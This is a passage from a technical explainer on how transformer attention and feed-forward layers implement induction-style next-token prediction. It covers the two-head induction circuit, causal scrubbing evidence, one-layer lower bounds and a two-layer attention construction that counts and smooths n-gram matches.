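# How Attention and Feed-Forward Layers Together Carry Out Induction-Style Next-Token Prediction

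## The parts of a transformer and the induction task

Induction-style next-token prediction continues a pattern that has already occurred in the same text. If a sequence contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the model raises the probability of B. Large language models do this even with random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary language can't help. These models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

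A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which transform the information at each position. The usual explanation of induction relies almost entirely on attention. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) developed it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* using small models without feed-forward layers. They also noted that feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An account of induction in full models therefore has to include what these layers contribute.

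### From text to vectors and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up each input token in this table, which turns the text into a sequence of vectors, one per position. In the original transformer each vector had 512 entries.

The vector at each position then serves as a running total, called the residual stream. Every layer computes its output from these totals and adds it to them. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, since layers have no other way to pass results to one another. Whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

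A token's embedding is the same at every position, so a transformer needs another way to represent word order. Vaswani and colleagues added a positional encoding to each embedding, using sines and cosines to compute a vector from the position number. They got nearly identical results when they used position vectors learned during training instead. Other designs leave the embeddings unchanged and adjust attention according to the distance between two positions, which makes it easy to attend to the previous position.

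After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at position n into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the token at position n+1 by exponentiating each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Most models also apply layer normalisation, which rescales a position's vector to a standard size.

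### Attention heads

An attention head computes a weighted average over positions. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. The head has four matrices of learned weights, Q, K, V and O. It multiplies xᵢ by Q to get a query, and multiplies each xⱼ by K to get a key and by V to get a value. The match between query and key sets how much position i takes from position j:

score(i, j) = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) / √d

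weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

output(i) = O Σⱼ weight(i, j) Vxⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original model. Both sums run only over positions up to and including i. This restriction is called causal masking. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Without it, a model in training could copy the token it was supposed to predict.

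The exponential makes attention selective. Scores of 5, 0 and 0 become weights of roughly 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007, so the head's output comes almost entirely from one position. If two positions have equally high scores, they share the weight equally and the head returns the average of their values. Much of the later discussion of counting depends on this averaging.

Elhage and colleagues point out that Q and K determine where a head takes information from, while V and O separately determine what information it carries. Once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the incoming vectors. A layer usually runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original model, and adds up their outputs.

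### Feed-forward layers

The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, applies two matrices with a nonlinear step between them:

FFN(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The function max(0, ·) is called ReLU. Each row of W₁ defines a hidden unit that computes a weighted sum, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the unit can act as a threshold. The original transformer had 2,048 hidden units per layer, four times the width of its residual stream.

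Vaswani and colleagues apply this network "to each position separately and identically". *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) expresses this property as [FFN(X)]ᵢ = FFN(xᵢ), where X is the whole row of vectors. The output at position i depends only on xᵢ.

A feed-forward layer can still use context, because attention may already have brought information from other positions into xᵢ. Suppose one entry of xᵢ is 1 when the current token is C, and another is 1 when the previous token was A. A hidden unit that adds the two entries, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU outputs 1 only when both conditions hold. The first entry can come straight from the embedding, but an attention head must have supplied the second.

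### The induction task

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-designed transformer weights, illustrates the task with the sequence A C A B D A C D C A. The last token is A. The most recent earlier A, at position 6, was followed by C, so the prediction is C. A variant of the task predicts the most frequent successor. That is also C here, since C has followed A twice and B has followed it once. The two rules can give different predictions. At position 9 the current token is C, which has been followed once by A and later once by D. The most-recent rule gives D, while the frequency rule gives a tie, which Yang and colleagues break alphabetically in favour of A.

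A statistical version of the task asks for probabilities instead of a single answer. It assumes that a Markov chain of order k generated the sequence, meaning that the next token depends only on the last k tokens. The natural estimate then comes from counting. Let c stand for the last k tokens, N(c, s) for the number of earlier places where c was followed by s, and N(c) for the number of earlier places where c was followed by anything. The conditional k-gram estimate, which *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) defines formally, is

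p(s) = N(c, s) / N(c).

The choice of k matters a great deal, even in ten tokens:

| Order k | Last k tokens | What followed them earlier | Estimate for the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | all ten tokens count | A 4/10, C 3/10, D 2/10, B 1/10 |
| 1 | A | C, B, C | C 2/3, B 1/3 |
| 2 | C A | B | B 1 |
| 3 | D C A | nothing | undefined |

With k = 1 the estimate uses pairs of adjacent tokens (bigrams), and with k = 0 it uses single-token frequencies (unigrams). A longer context is more specific but leaves fewer matches to count, and at k = 3 there are none.

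The standard remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, study first-order chains whose transition probabilities are uniformly random. For these chains, the best estimate is (N(c, s) + 1) / (N(c) + S), where S is the vocabulary size. In the example S is 4, so the order-1 estimate becomes 3/7 for C, 2/7 for B and 1/7 each for A and D. At order 3, the same correction gives every token a probability of 1/4, which is sensible when the context is new.

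A statistical induction head is an attention head that does this counting by giving equal weight to every position that followed an earlier match. Its output is an average of the tokens at those positions, and that average contains the fractions in the table.

### Knowledge in the weights and in the context

A transformer can complete some bigrams using only the current token. Elhage and colleagues consider a "zero-layer" transformer, which embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it. At best, such a model can store how often each token follows each other token in its training data. In larger models, the same direct path helps predict cases such as "Obama" after "Barack". This is in-weights knowledge, which is stored in the parameters during training and stays the same for every input.

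Induction uses in-context knowledge, which comes from the current sequence. Edelman and colleagues isolate it in their experiments by generating each training sequence from a new Markov chain with two or three possible tokens. The bigram statistics differ between sequences, so no single stored table fits them all.

Predicting ordinary text takes both general statistics and information from the context. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses a synthetic task that combines the two. Most characters in its sequences follow the bigram statistics of a small Shakespeare corpus with 65 distinct characters. A few "trigger" characters instead have a successor chosen anew for each sequence. For example, every "a" in one sequence might be followed by "b" and every "t" by "s". A model can learn the Shakespeare bigrams during training, but it has to get the trigger pairs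 from the context. The network also needs a way to choose between a successor retrieved from the context and the stored statistics when they conflict.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this contrast by feeding a model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. They define an induction head as one that attends to the token B that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token A, and whose output raises B's logit. Because the tokens are random, memorised word pairs don't help the model, but it can still use the induction rule, which works for any A and B.

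Induction is a narrow part of in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) distinguishes tasks whose answer appears in the input from tasks whose answer does not. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the right continuation is "Cairo". No head can copy that word from the prompt, so the model has to take the pattern from the context and the capital from its weights.

### The missing record

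In the ten-token example, the prediction at the final A depends on the tokens at positions 2, 4 and 7, because each came right after an A. A first-layer attention head at position 10 has no direct way to find them. Its query can encode "A", but each key in this layer reflects only the token at its own position and the position itself. The query therefore matches positions 1, 3 and 6, and copying from those positions returns A.

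When the sequence enters the network, the vector at position 7 encodes the token C and its position, but not that A came before it. The vector at position 6 has no information about the C that follows, because causal masking keeps every later token out of it.

A feed-forward layer cannot create the record either. At position 7 it receives only the vector for a C in seventh place, so its output is the same whether A or D is at position 6, however wide or deep the layer is. An attention layer must first move the information from position 6 to position 7. In the standard two-head circuit, a previous-token head writes the identity of each token into the position after it, and an induction head in a later layer matches the current token against those records.

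Bietti and colleagues compared one-layer and two-layer transformers by their accuracy on the trigger characters in their task, excluding the first occurrence of each. When every sequence used the same triggers, the two-layer model scored over 99 per cent and the one-layer model around 55 per cent. When the triggers varied between sequences, the two-layer model still reached 95 per cent. Theoretical lower bounds for one-layer models also suggest that the second layer helps.

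### Representing, learning and using a mechanism

The claim that a transformer "can do" induction may mean that suitable weights exist, that training finds them, or that a particular trained model relies on them, and each of these needs separate evidence.

A researcher can show that suitable weights exist by construction, which means writing down every matrix and proving what the network outputs. Such proofs are often idealised. For example, Edelman and colleagues give weights for a two-layer, attention-only transformer that computes bigram statistics, but the match becomes exact only as a scale factor in the attention scores grows without limit. A construction also doesn't show whether training would find those weights.

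Training theory addresses that question by analyzing gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce prediction error. The mathematics is much harder, and the results are narrower. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that two layers with one head each can represent the conditional k-gram estimate for every k, but its proof that gradient descent learns an induction head covers only first-order chains and a simplified version of the network.

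Researchers can also train a network and compare it with the construction. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* for second-order chains over five tokens. They built two disentangled transformers, which are simplified models that place layer outputs side by side instead of adding them. They set most of the first model's weights by hand and trained the second from scratch. They also trained a standard transformer with a feed-forward layer. All three models copied the previous two tokens in the first layer and matched contexts in the second.

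Besides counting exact matches, the trained models smoothed the counts in one of two ways, depending on the task. They gave weight to partial matches or used a special start-of-sequence token to add a constant. The hard-matching limit in earlier constructions is therefore only one extreme of what the circuit can do. The comparison is good evidence of what models learn in this setting, but similar attention patterns alone do not show what each part contributes to the output.

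To find out what a trained model relies on, researchers have to intervene on its internal signals. In ablation, they remove a signal, for instance by setting a head's output to zero, and measure how the predictions change. In patching, they replace the signal with one recorded on another input. In the running example, a researcher could take the vector at position 7 from a sequence where D preceded C and insert it into the original run just before the second layer. If the model then gives C less probability after the final A, the original prediction relied partly on the record of the previous token.

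Olsson and colleagues ablated individual heads more than 50,000 times across 34 transformers. They describe their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium-strength and causal for small models with feed-forward layers, and correlational for large models.

Ablations can mislead when a network has a second way to do the same job. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) took pretrained language models and removed the heads that copy single tokens. The models then paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied word for word, because other heads, which copy whole words as units of meaning, still worked. A test that scored only the output's meaning could have missed the damage.

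## The two-head circuit read from the weights of small models

Elhage and colleagues looked for the induction circuit in models small enough to analyze by multiplying their weight matrices. They trained transformers with zero, one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, typically with 12 heads per layer and 64 dimensions per head. They added positional information only to the queries and keys, just before each head compared them, and not to the residual stream, so heads could copy a token but not its position.

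### Where a head looks and what it copies

The attention score between positions i and j depends on (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ), which equals xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ, so only the product QᵀK matters. Similarly, the head always applies V and then O, so only the product OV matters. Each head therefore reduces to two matrices, QᵀK for where it attends and OV for what it copies.

In the first layer, xᵢ is a token's embedding, so both products can be computed for the whole vocabulary. If E is the embedding matrix and U the unembedding matrix, then EᵀQᵀKE is a table of attention scores for every pair of tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call the query-key (QK) circuit. UOVE, the output-value (OV) circuit, is a table of how attending to each token affects the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

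In a one-layer model, these tables and the direct path from embedding to unembedding describe everything the network computes. Each head handles patterns of the form "A … B C", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. When the current token is B, the head attends back to A, which raises the logit of C. Because the two tables are separate, they can't encode every three-way combination. For example, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also has to promote "keep … in bay".

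Most heads in one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, so that C was the same token as A or a similar one. This is a crude form of in-context learning. The head repeats an earlier token wherever general statistics make it plausible, without using what came before that token in the current text.

### From one head's output to another head's keys

A second-layer head reads the residual stream after the first-layer heads have added their outputs. Those outputs can enter its queries, keys or values, and these three cases are called Q-, K- and V-composition. Q-composition and K-composition change where the second-layer head attends, and induction relies on K-composition. V-composition changes what the second-layer head copies, and the first-layer and second-layer heads then behave like a single combined head.

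In the sequence "A B … A", A is at positions 1 and n, and B is at position 2. The embedding of A is e(A). The subscript p marks the previous-token head, and r marks the induction head, which reads the previous-token head's output.

1. At position 2, the previous-token head attends to position 1 and adds OₚVₚe(A) to the residual stream. The vector there now contains B's embedding and a record of A.
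2. At position n, the induction head turns the current token into a query, Qᵣe(A).
3. Its key at position 2 is Kᵣ(e(B) + OₚVₚe(A)). The dot product with the query includes the term e(A)ᵀMe(A), where M = QᵣᵀKᵣOₚVₚ.
4. If M gives high scores to identical tokens and low scores to different ones, position 2 receives most of the attention. Position 1 does not, because its key has no record of a preceding A.
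5. The induction head copies OᵣVᵣe(B) into position n, and the unembedding turns it into a higher logit for B.

Step 5 also requires Vᵣ to pick out B's embedding from the vector at position 2 and largely ignore the record of A, which the same vector contains. When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has no effect.

To find such pairs of heads, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly the later head reads the directions in which the earlier one writes. For K-composition, their score is

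‖QᵣᵀKᵣOₚVₚ‖ / (‖QᵣᵀKᵣ‖ ‖OₚVₚ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value they would expect from random matrices. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, later derived this baseline exactly: if the directions of either head are random, the squared score averages 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, the only substantial composition seemed to be K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. When the researchers fed the model a random token sequence repeated three times, the second-layer heads attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, as the circuit requires.

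They also tested whether V-composition, in which one head copies the output of another, mattered. They ran the model once and saved its attention weights, then ran it again with those weights fixed and no head outputs added to the residual stream, which left only the direct path from embeddings to logits. In a third run, they added the head outputs saved from the second, which had been computed from the embeddings alone. The change in loss between successive runs measures the contribution of chains of each length. V-composition contributed little, so later heads used earlier ones mainly to determine where to attend.

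The composition diagram was later corrected because a software bug had made it respond especially strongly to induction and filter out other links. In the corrected version, the link to the previous-token head remains just as important, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even this model used more than the minimal two-head circuit.

### The copying score

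A composition score shows that two heads are connected, but not that they match and copy tokens. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to test for matching and copying. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix if multiplying by the matrix only rescales it, and the eigenvalue λ is the scale factor. When the matrix is UOVE, v is a weighted group of tokens. A positive λ means that attending to the group raises the logits of the same group. The group can be as narrow as different capitalisations of one word or as broad as all plural nouns.

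Copying requires positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix should have as many negative as positive ones, and many complex ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the resulting measure of copying as the number of positive real eigenvalues of the full OV matrix. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree, and inspection of the tables was consistent with this.

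The score can mislead, because positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

| Effect on the logit of | Attending to X | Attending to Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | −2 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |

The matrix's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to X lowers X's own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat the score as strong evidence of copying rather than proof.

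For induction heads, they applied the test twice, once to the OV circuit and once to the part of the QK circuit that passes through the previous-token head. The second matrix is M from the walk-through, extended to the vocabulary, and its positive eigenvalues mean that identical tokens get higher attention scores. For all the induction heads, both matrices had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. The researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but that did not guarantee the result, because a strong connection could have had negative eigenvalues and nothing in the selection favoured copying OV circuits. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, also found a fairly simple structure in the weights that implement an induction head.

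### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Even if the weights contain this circuit, the heads might use other information too. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test this. Researchers state precisely which internal signals they think matter for a behaviour, then replace every other signal with its value on a different, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's predictions should hardly change.

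Replacing a signal with one from another text is a better test than setting it to zero or to its average. Those two methods can push the model into states it never normally enters, which alone may raise the loss. A signal from another text keeps its usual size and variation but contains no information about the current text.

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. It measured the model's loss on web text, only at tokens where induction tends to help predict the next token. Replacing the outputs of the model's two induction heads with their outputs on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. A hypothesis scores 100 per cent if the scrubbed model's loss is 0.160 and 0 per cent if it is 0.213.

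The simple account says that the induction heads' queries and values come straight from token embeddings, while their keys come from the previous-token head. The researchers scrubbed the three inputs one at a time and then all together, and the joint test recovered 35 per cent. They then refined the account in steps:

| Signals allowed to reach the induction heads | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
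|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads on those tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also three heads treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The simple account did worst on the queries. First-layer heads change the current token's vector before the induction heads read it, so the query does not depend only on the token's embedding. Three of these first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in a passage, for example, one of them also attends to the earlier ones. The last refinement works because all copies have the same embedding, which makes the output nearly the same as if the head had attended only to the current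 position.

The allowance for three tokens reflects matching on longer contexts. If the text contains "X A B … X A", the match on "X A" is stronger evidence for B than a match on "A" alone. A cruder test on a similar model also suggests that longer matches matter. Replacing the first head's attention scores with exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent of the loss that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, attention to exact single-token matches recovered about 65 per cent, and including two-token matches added another 10 percentage points.

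These percentages are hard to interpret. Errors in the query and the key can compound, so a score of 35 per cent does not mean that the account is 35 per cent true. The score can also make the account look more complete than it is if the hypothesis leaves out parts of the model that suppress induction, because scrubbing removes their effect. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the results showed induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had claimed, and also admitted to being confused about what the numbers meant.

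Elhage and colleagues presented the two-head circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head, and mentioned other two-layer models with heads that look further back. *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes two uses of the term "induction head", one for this mechanism and one for any head that shows induction behaviour on repeated random tokens. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in larger models by this behaviour, which does not establish that the heads use the two-head mechanism. According to the scrubbing results, the two-head circuit is a good short description of the main path, but a substantial part of the computation happens outside it.

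### Whether a narrow head can carry a token

The walk-through also assumes that heads can move whole tokens, but their limited width makes this doubtful. GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions, but each head passes its values through only 64. In a two-layer attention-only model with a stream of 256 dimensions and eight heads, each head has 32. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. The head must therefore compress the copy of B that it moves to the last position, and position 2 has to hold both B and the record of A.

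A network might handle this in at least two ways. It could store a compressed copy of A in dimensions that B's embedding doesn't use, then send a compressed copy of B through the induction head. The network can compress A heavily because the head only needs it for matching, but the copy of B must keep enough information to distinguish B from every other token.

Alternatively, the previous-token head could add A with its sign flipped, leaving B − A at position 2. This difference would serve as both key and value. The induction head would then copy it to the last position, where the residual stream already contains A, giving (B − A) + A = B. The cancellation would work only if both tokens passed through the heads with little loss.

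An experiment compared these ideas with the behaviour of the 256-dimensional model. Each input was a sequence of random tokens containing "A B", followed by ten more random tokens and a final A. The control was the same sequence with everything except the final A shuffled. Induction strength was how much the log-odds of B rose from the control to the intact sequence, averaged over 256 sequences for each token in each role.

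Strength varied widely between tokens but was fairly high for almost all of them, so the model had not saved space by handling only a small subset. It varied about as much across tokens in the role of A as across tokens in the role of B. This counts against compression in separate dimensions, which should make strength depend more on how well B is preserved.

Induction also raised the probability of tokens whose unembedding vectors resemble B's. Their increase was roughly halfway between those of B and random tokens. This suggests a compressed copy, but the effect weakened sharply from B to its nearest neighbour, then only slightly from there to the fifteenth. Simple blurring would produce a more gradual decline, and neither hypothesis fits the results well.

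The capacity limit mainly makes copying less precise rather than impossible. Suppose each token has its own unit vector in a 32-dimensional space. A vector's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with any other token's vector is less than 1, so the right token always scores highest. But with thousands of tokens, some vectors have to lie close together, and their scores will be close too. A narrow head can therefore identify B while also raising the scores of similar tokens, which is broadly what the experiment found.

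In another two-layer model, the previous-token head wrote its record into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix mapped it back to the usual token embedding. This favours separate storage over cancellation but does not settle the question. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports signals between heads in subspaces of one or two dimensions, in one case of Q-composition and one of V-composition. It does not report this for K-composition, the kind that induction needs.

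Wang found that deleting a particular two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream removed 82 to 96 per cent of induction in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Two dimensions could hardly separate tens of thousands of tokens by a useful margin, so the subspace more likely carries something the mechanism needs for every token than the identities of the copied tokens.

### Recovering the circuit by perturbing weights

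Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, found the same circuit without tracing signals between heads. They used a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters, trained on a subset of the Pile, a large text dataset. For each head, they sampled many small changes to its weights, favouring changes that kept the overall loss low. They then measured how the overall loss and the loss on a specific next token varied together.

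If the changes that make a token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, the head probably helps to predict that token. If those changes tend to lower the loss, the head probably hinders that prediction. The researchers call this measure a susceptibility. They computed it for every head on 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, which gave a table of tokens by heads for each layer. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation in each table.

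The largest pattern covered all heads alike and appeared to reflect word boundaries. The second largest separated the induction circuit from the other heads. It had positive weights for two induction heads, two previous-token heads and one current-token head, all of which earlier work on the same model had assigned to the circuit, and negative weights for all other heads. In the data, this pattern contrasted word endings with repeated pairs of tokens that are uncommon in general text. The split between heads appeared in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starting points.

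This pattern accounts for only 1.83 per cent of the total variation in the first layer and 0.39 per cent in the second. Its interpretation also depends on the earlier labels, and the researchers name the quality of their sampling as the method's main limitation. Still, the agreement across four models is unlikely to be due to chance. The current-token head is also informative, because causal scrubbing had found that such heads feed the induction heads' queries in a different model. Susceptibilities show which heads belong together, but not what information passes between them or whether it enters a query, a key or a value.

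### What the missing feed-forward layers leave open

All the two-layer models in these studies lack feed-forward layers, and the weight analysis depends on that. Once the attention weights are fixed, an attention-only model is linear from tokens to logits, so its matrices can be multiplied into tables. With a feed-forward layer, Elhage and colleagues can still expand the input to a hidden unit, where W₁E gives the effect of the current token and W₁OVE gives the effect of a token that a head attends to. But the unit then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, so no single table describes the result for all inputs.

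In a standard transformer, a feed-forward layer sits between the previous-token head and the induction head. It could transform the record of A before the induction head reads it, or combine the last two tokens into one feature for matching. A later feed-forward layer could adjust the copied prediction or weigh it against stored statistics. An attention-only model has no feed-forward layers, so its circuit can't show how a full model would divide the computation between attention and feed-forward layers.

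Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in larger models with feed-forward layers, again built on K-composition with a previous-token head. Attention accounts for one-third of the parameters in such models, but the researchers expected to understand less than a third of the model through attention alone, because many heads interact with feed-forward layers.

Wang extended the composition score to these layers by treating each hidden unit as reading one direction of the residual stream and writing another. In pretrained models, Wang recovered the known induction circuits from the strongest links between heads, without selecting any behaviour in advance. However, a strong link between a head and a hidden unit shows only that the weights allow a signal to pass. Whether the unit responds and how that affects the prediction depend on the input.

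## What attention layers can compute by themselves

Researchers can test how much of the induction task needs feed-forward layers by building models without them. A single attention layer is not enough for the task, with or without a feed-forward layer after it, unless the model grows with the length of its input. Two attention layers can count exact matches and smooth the counts. A third layer lets a model also identify which earlier positions matter in a given sequence.

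### Why one attention layer is not enough

In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on sequences of n tokens only if hmp is at least proportional to n, where h is the number of heads, m is the width of the residual stream and p is the number of bits in each stored number. In their version of the task, the most recent match decides the answer. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant width and about log n bits per number, provided the vocabulary has no more than n tokens.

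The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a string of k bits. Bob has a number i and wants to know the bit at position i in Alice's string. Alice doesn't know i and may send only one message, so she needs at least k bits. With fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would get a wrong answer at some position where the strings differ. A small one-layer transformer would let Alice do better than this:

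1. Alice and Bob write a sequence of n = 2k + 1 tokens using the symbols 0, 1 and ?. Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob puts a ? just before the bit he wants and a 0 in every other odd position except the last, which always holds a ?. If Alice's string is 1011 and Bob wants the third bit, the sequence is 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?.
2. The earlier ? comes right before the bit Bob wants, so a transformer that solves the induction task outputs this bit at the last position.
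3. Each head at the last position averages values from all positions. Its query comes from the final ?, which both people know, so Alice can compute the scores and values for her own positions.
4. For each head, Alice sends the weighted average of her values, which is m numbers, and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds the terms for his positions and obtains the head's output to the required precision.
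5. Alice's message takes at most C·hmp bits for some constant C. Since it gives Bob his answer, C·hmp must be at least k, which is (n − 1)/2.

The head has to carry information about all of Alice's bits because its scores can't depend on the token just before each bit. In a two-layer model, a previous-token head makes that preceding token available at each bit's position.

Adding a feed-forward layer before or after the attention layer doesn't help, because the obstacle is again moving information between positions. Sanford and colleagues let Bob apply any function to the head outputs, however complicated, which covers a feed-forward layer after attention. They also allow any function of a token and its position to produce the queries, keys and values, which covers a feed-forward layer before attention.

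The argument depends on limited precision. With unlimited digits, attention could pack the whole input into one vector, and a large enough feed-forward layer could compute any function of it. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, shows that even with unlimited precision, a small feed-forward layer fails on a related task, function composition. The input lists the values φ(1), …, φ(n) of a function, and the model has to find φ(φ(1)). Either the width or the number of hidden units must grow as a power of n. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) gives a bound that also includes the number of heads. Kozachinskiy's proof uses inputs in which the first token, much like Bob's number, points to one of many two-valued tokens, so the same argument should extend to induction.

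*Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model size needed for lookup depends on how keys and values are arranged in the input. The input is a list of key-value pairs followed by one key, and the model has to return that key's value. If each key shares a position with its value, one attention head of width 4 can do this without a feed-forward layer, using about log N bits of precision for a vocabulary of N tokens. If keys and values occupy alternating positions, a one-layer model needs the product of its number of heads, width and precision to be at least (N log N)/3.

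Hampe and colleagues also construct a one-layer model whose size grows at this rate. Its feed-forward layers do the matching, but they need the attention head to first copy the entire input into a vector with 2N + 2 entries. A two-layer model of width 7 doesn't need to do this, because it first copies each key into the position of its value.

Trained models showed a similar contrast. With 100 pairs and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, randomly initialised one-layer models of width 16 or 32 learned the shared-position task almost perfectly. When keys and values were in alternate positions, accuracy stayed below 1 per cent. Reducing the task to 10 pairs and 20 tokens raised accuracy to only about 22 per cent.

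These bounds describe how a layer's size must grow with sequence length, and they barely constrain ordinary models on short texts. A layer with eight heads, a width of 512 and 16-bit numbers has hmp = 65,536, so the proof by Sanford and colleagues doesn't rule out a single layer of this size for sequences shorter than about 100,000 tokens. For shorter inputs, the evidence against one layer comes from training experiments, including Bietti and colleagues' comparison of one-layer and two-layer models.

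### A two-layer construction that counts

D'Angelo and colleagues construct a two-layer, attention-only model for Markov chains of any order k. The model is a disentangled transformer that receives each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for that token and 0 everywhere else.

The first layer has k copying heads. Head r gives a very high score to the position r steps back, whatever token is there, and copies that token. After this layer, position i holds k + 1 separate blocks containing xᵢ, xᵢ₋₁, …, xᵢ₋ₖ, where xᵢ is now the one-hot vector of the token at position i. For k = 1, the single copying head is the previous-token head of the standard circuit.

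The second layer has one head. At the last position T, it compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before each candidate position j. The current token x_T therefore has to match xⱼ₋₁, not xⱼ, and the token before it has to match xⱼ₋₂. The matching matrix shifts the comparison by one block, as in this example for k = 2:

| Block in the query | Compared with xⱼ | Compared with xⱼ₋₁ | Compared with xⱼ₋₂ |
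|---|---|---|---|
| x_T | 0 | β₁ | 0 |
| x_T₋₁ | 0 | 0 | β₂ |
| x_T₋₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each β is multiplied by an identity matrix, so it adds to the score only if the two tokens are the same. A candidate that matches at both lags scores β₁ + β₂, and one that matches at neither scores 0. The head then averages the tokens xⱼ at the candidate positions. Since these are one-hot vectors, the average is a probability distribution, and the output matrix only needs to select it.

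The result is

p(s) = (e^κ/S + Σ_M e^β(M) N_M(s)) / (e^κ + Σ_M e^β(M) N_M).

M is a set of lags, and the sums run over every possible M. N_M(s) is the number of candidate positions that hold token s and match the current context at exactly the lags in M. N_M is the sum of N_M(s) over all tokens, and β(M) is the sum of the βs for the lags in M. S is the vocabulary size. κ is the attention score of an optional beginning-of-sequence token, and the two e^κ terms disappear if there is no such token.

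### Exact counts, partial matches and pseudo-counts

The sequence A B C A C A B A shows what these parameters do when k = 1. The last token is A, so a candidate position matches if the token before it is also A:

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | B | C | A | C | A | B | A |
| Token before it | A | B | C | A | C | A | B |
| Weight, exact matches only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
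| Weight, matches favoured 10 to 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

As β grows, attention concentrates entirely on the matching positions. These hold B, C and B, so the model predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. This is the conditional k-gram estimate for k = 1. It assigns A a probability of 0 based on only three matches.

With a smaller β, the non-matching positions keep some weight. A match gets e^β times as much weight as a non-match, which is 10 times as much when β is about 2.3. B then gets 20 units of weight, C gets 11 (10 from its match and 1 from position 3), and A gets 3, for a total of 34.

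| Estimate for the next token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Matches favoured 10 to 1 | 3/34 | 20/34 | 11/34 |
| Exact matches with a pseudo-count of 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The middle row equals a weighted average of the exact bigram estimate, with weight 27/34, and the plain token frequencies at positions 2 to 8, with weight 7/34. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing in classical language models is similar but uses fixed weights. In the attention circuit, the weights depend on how many matches the sequence contains. If there are none, the estimate uses only the token frequencies.

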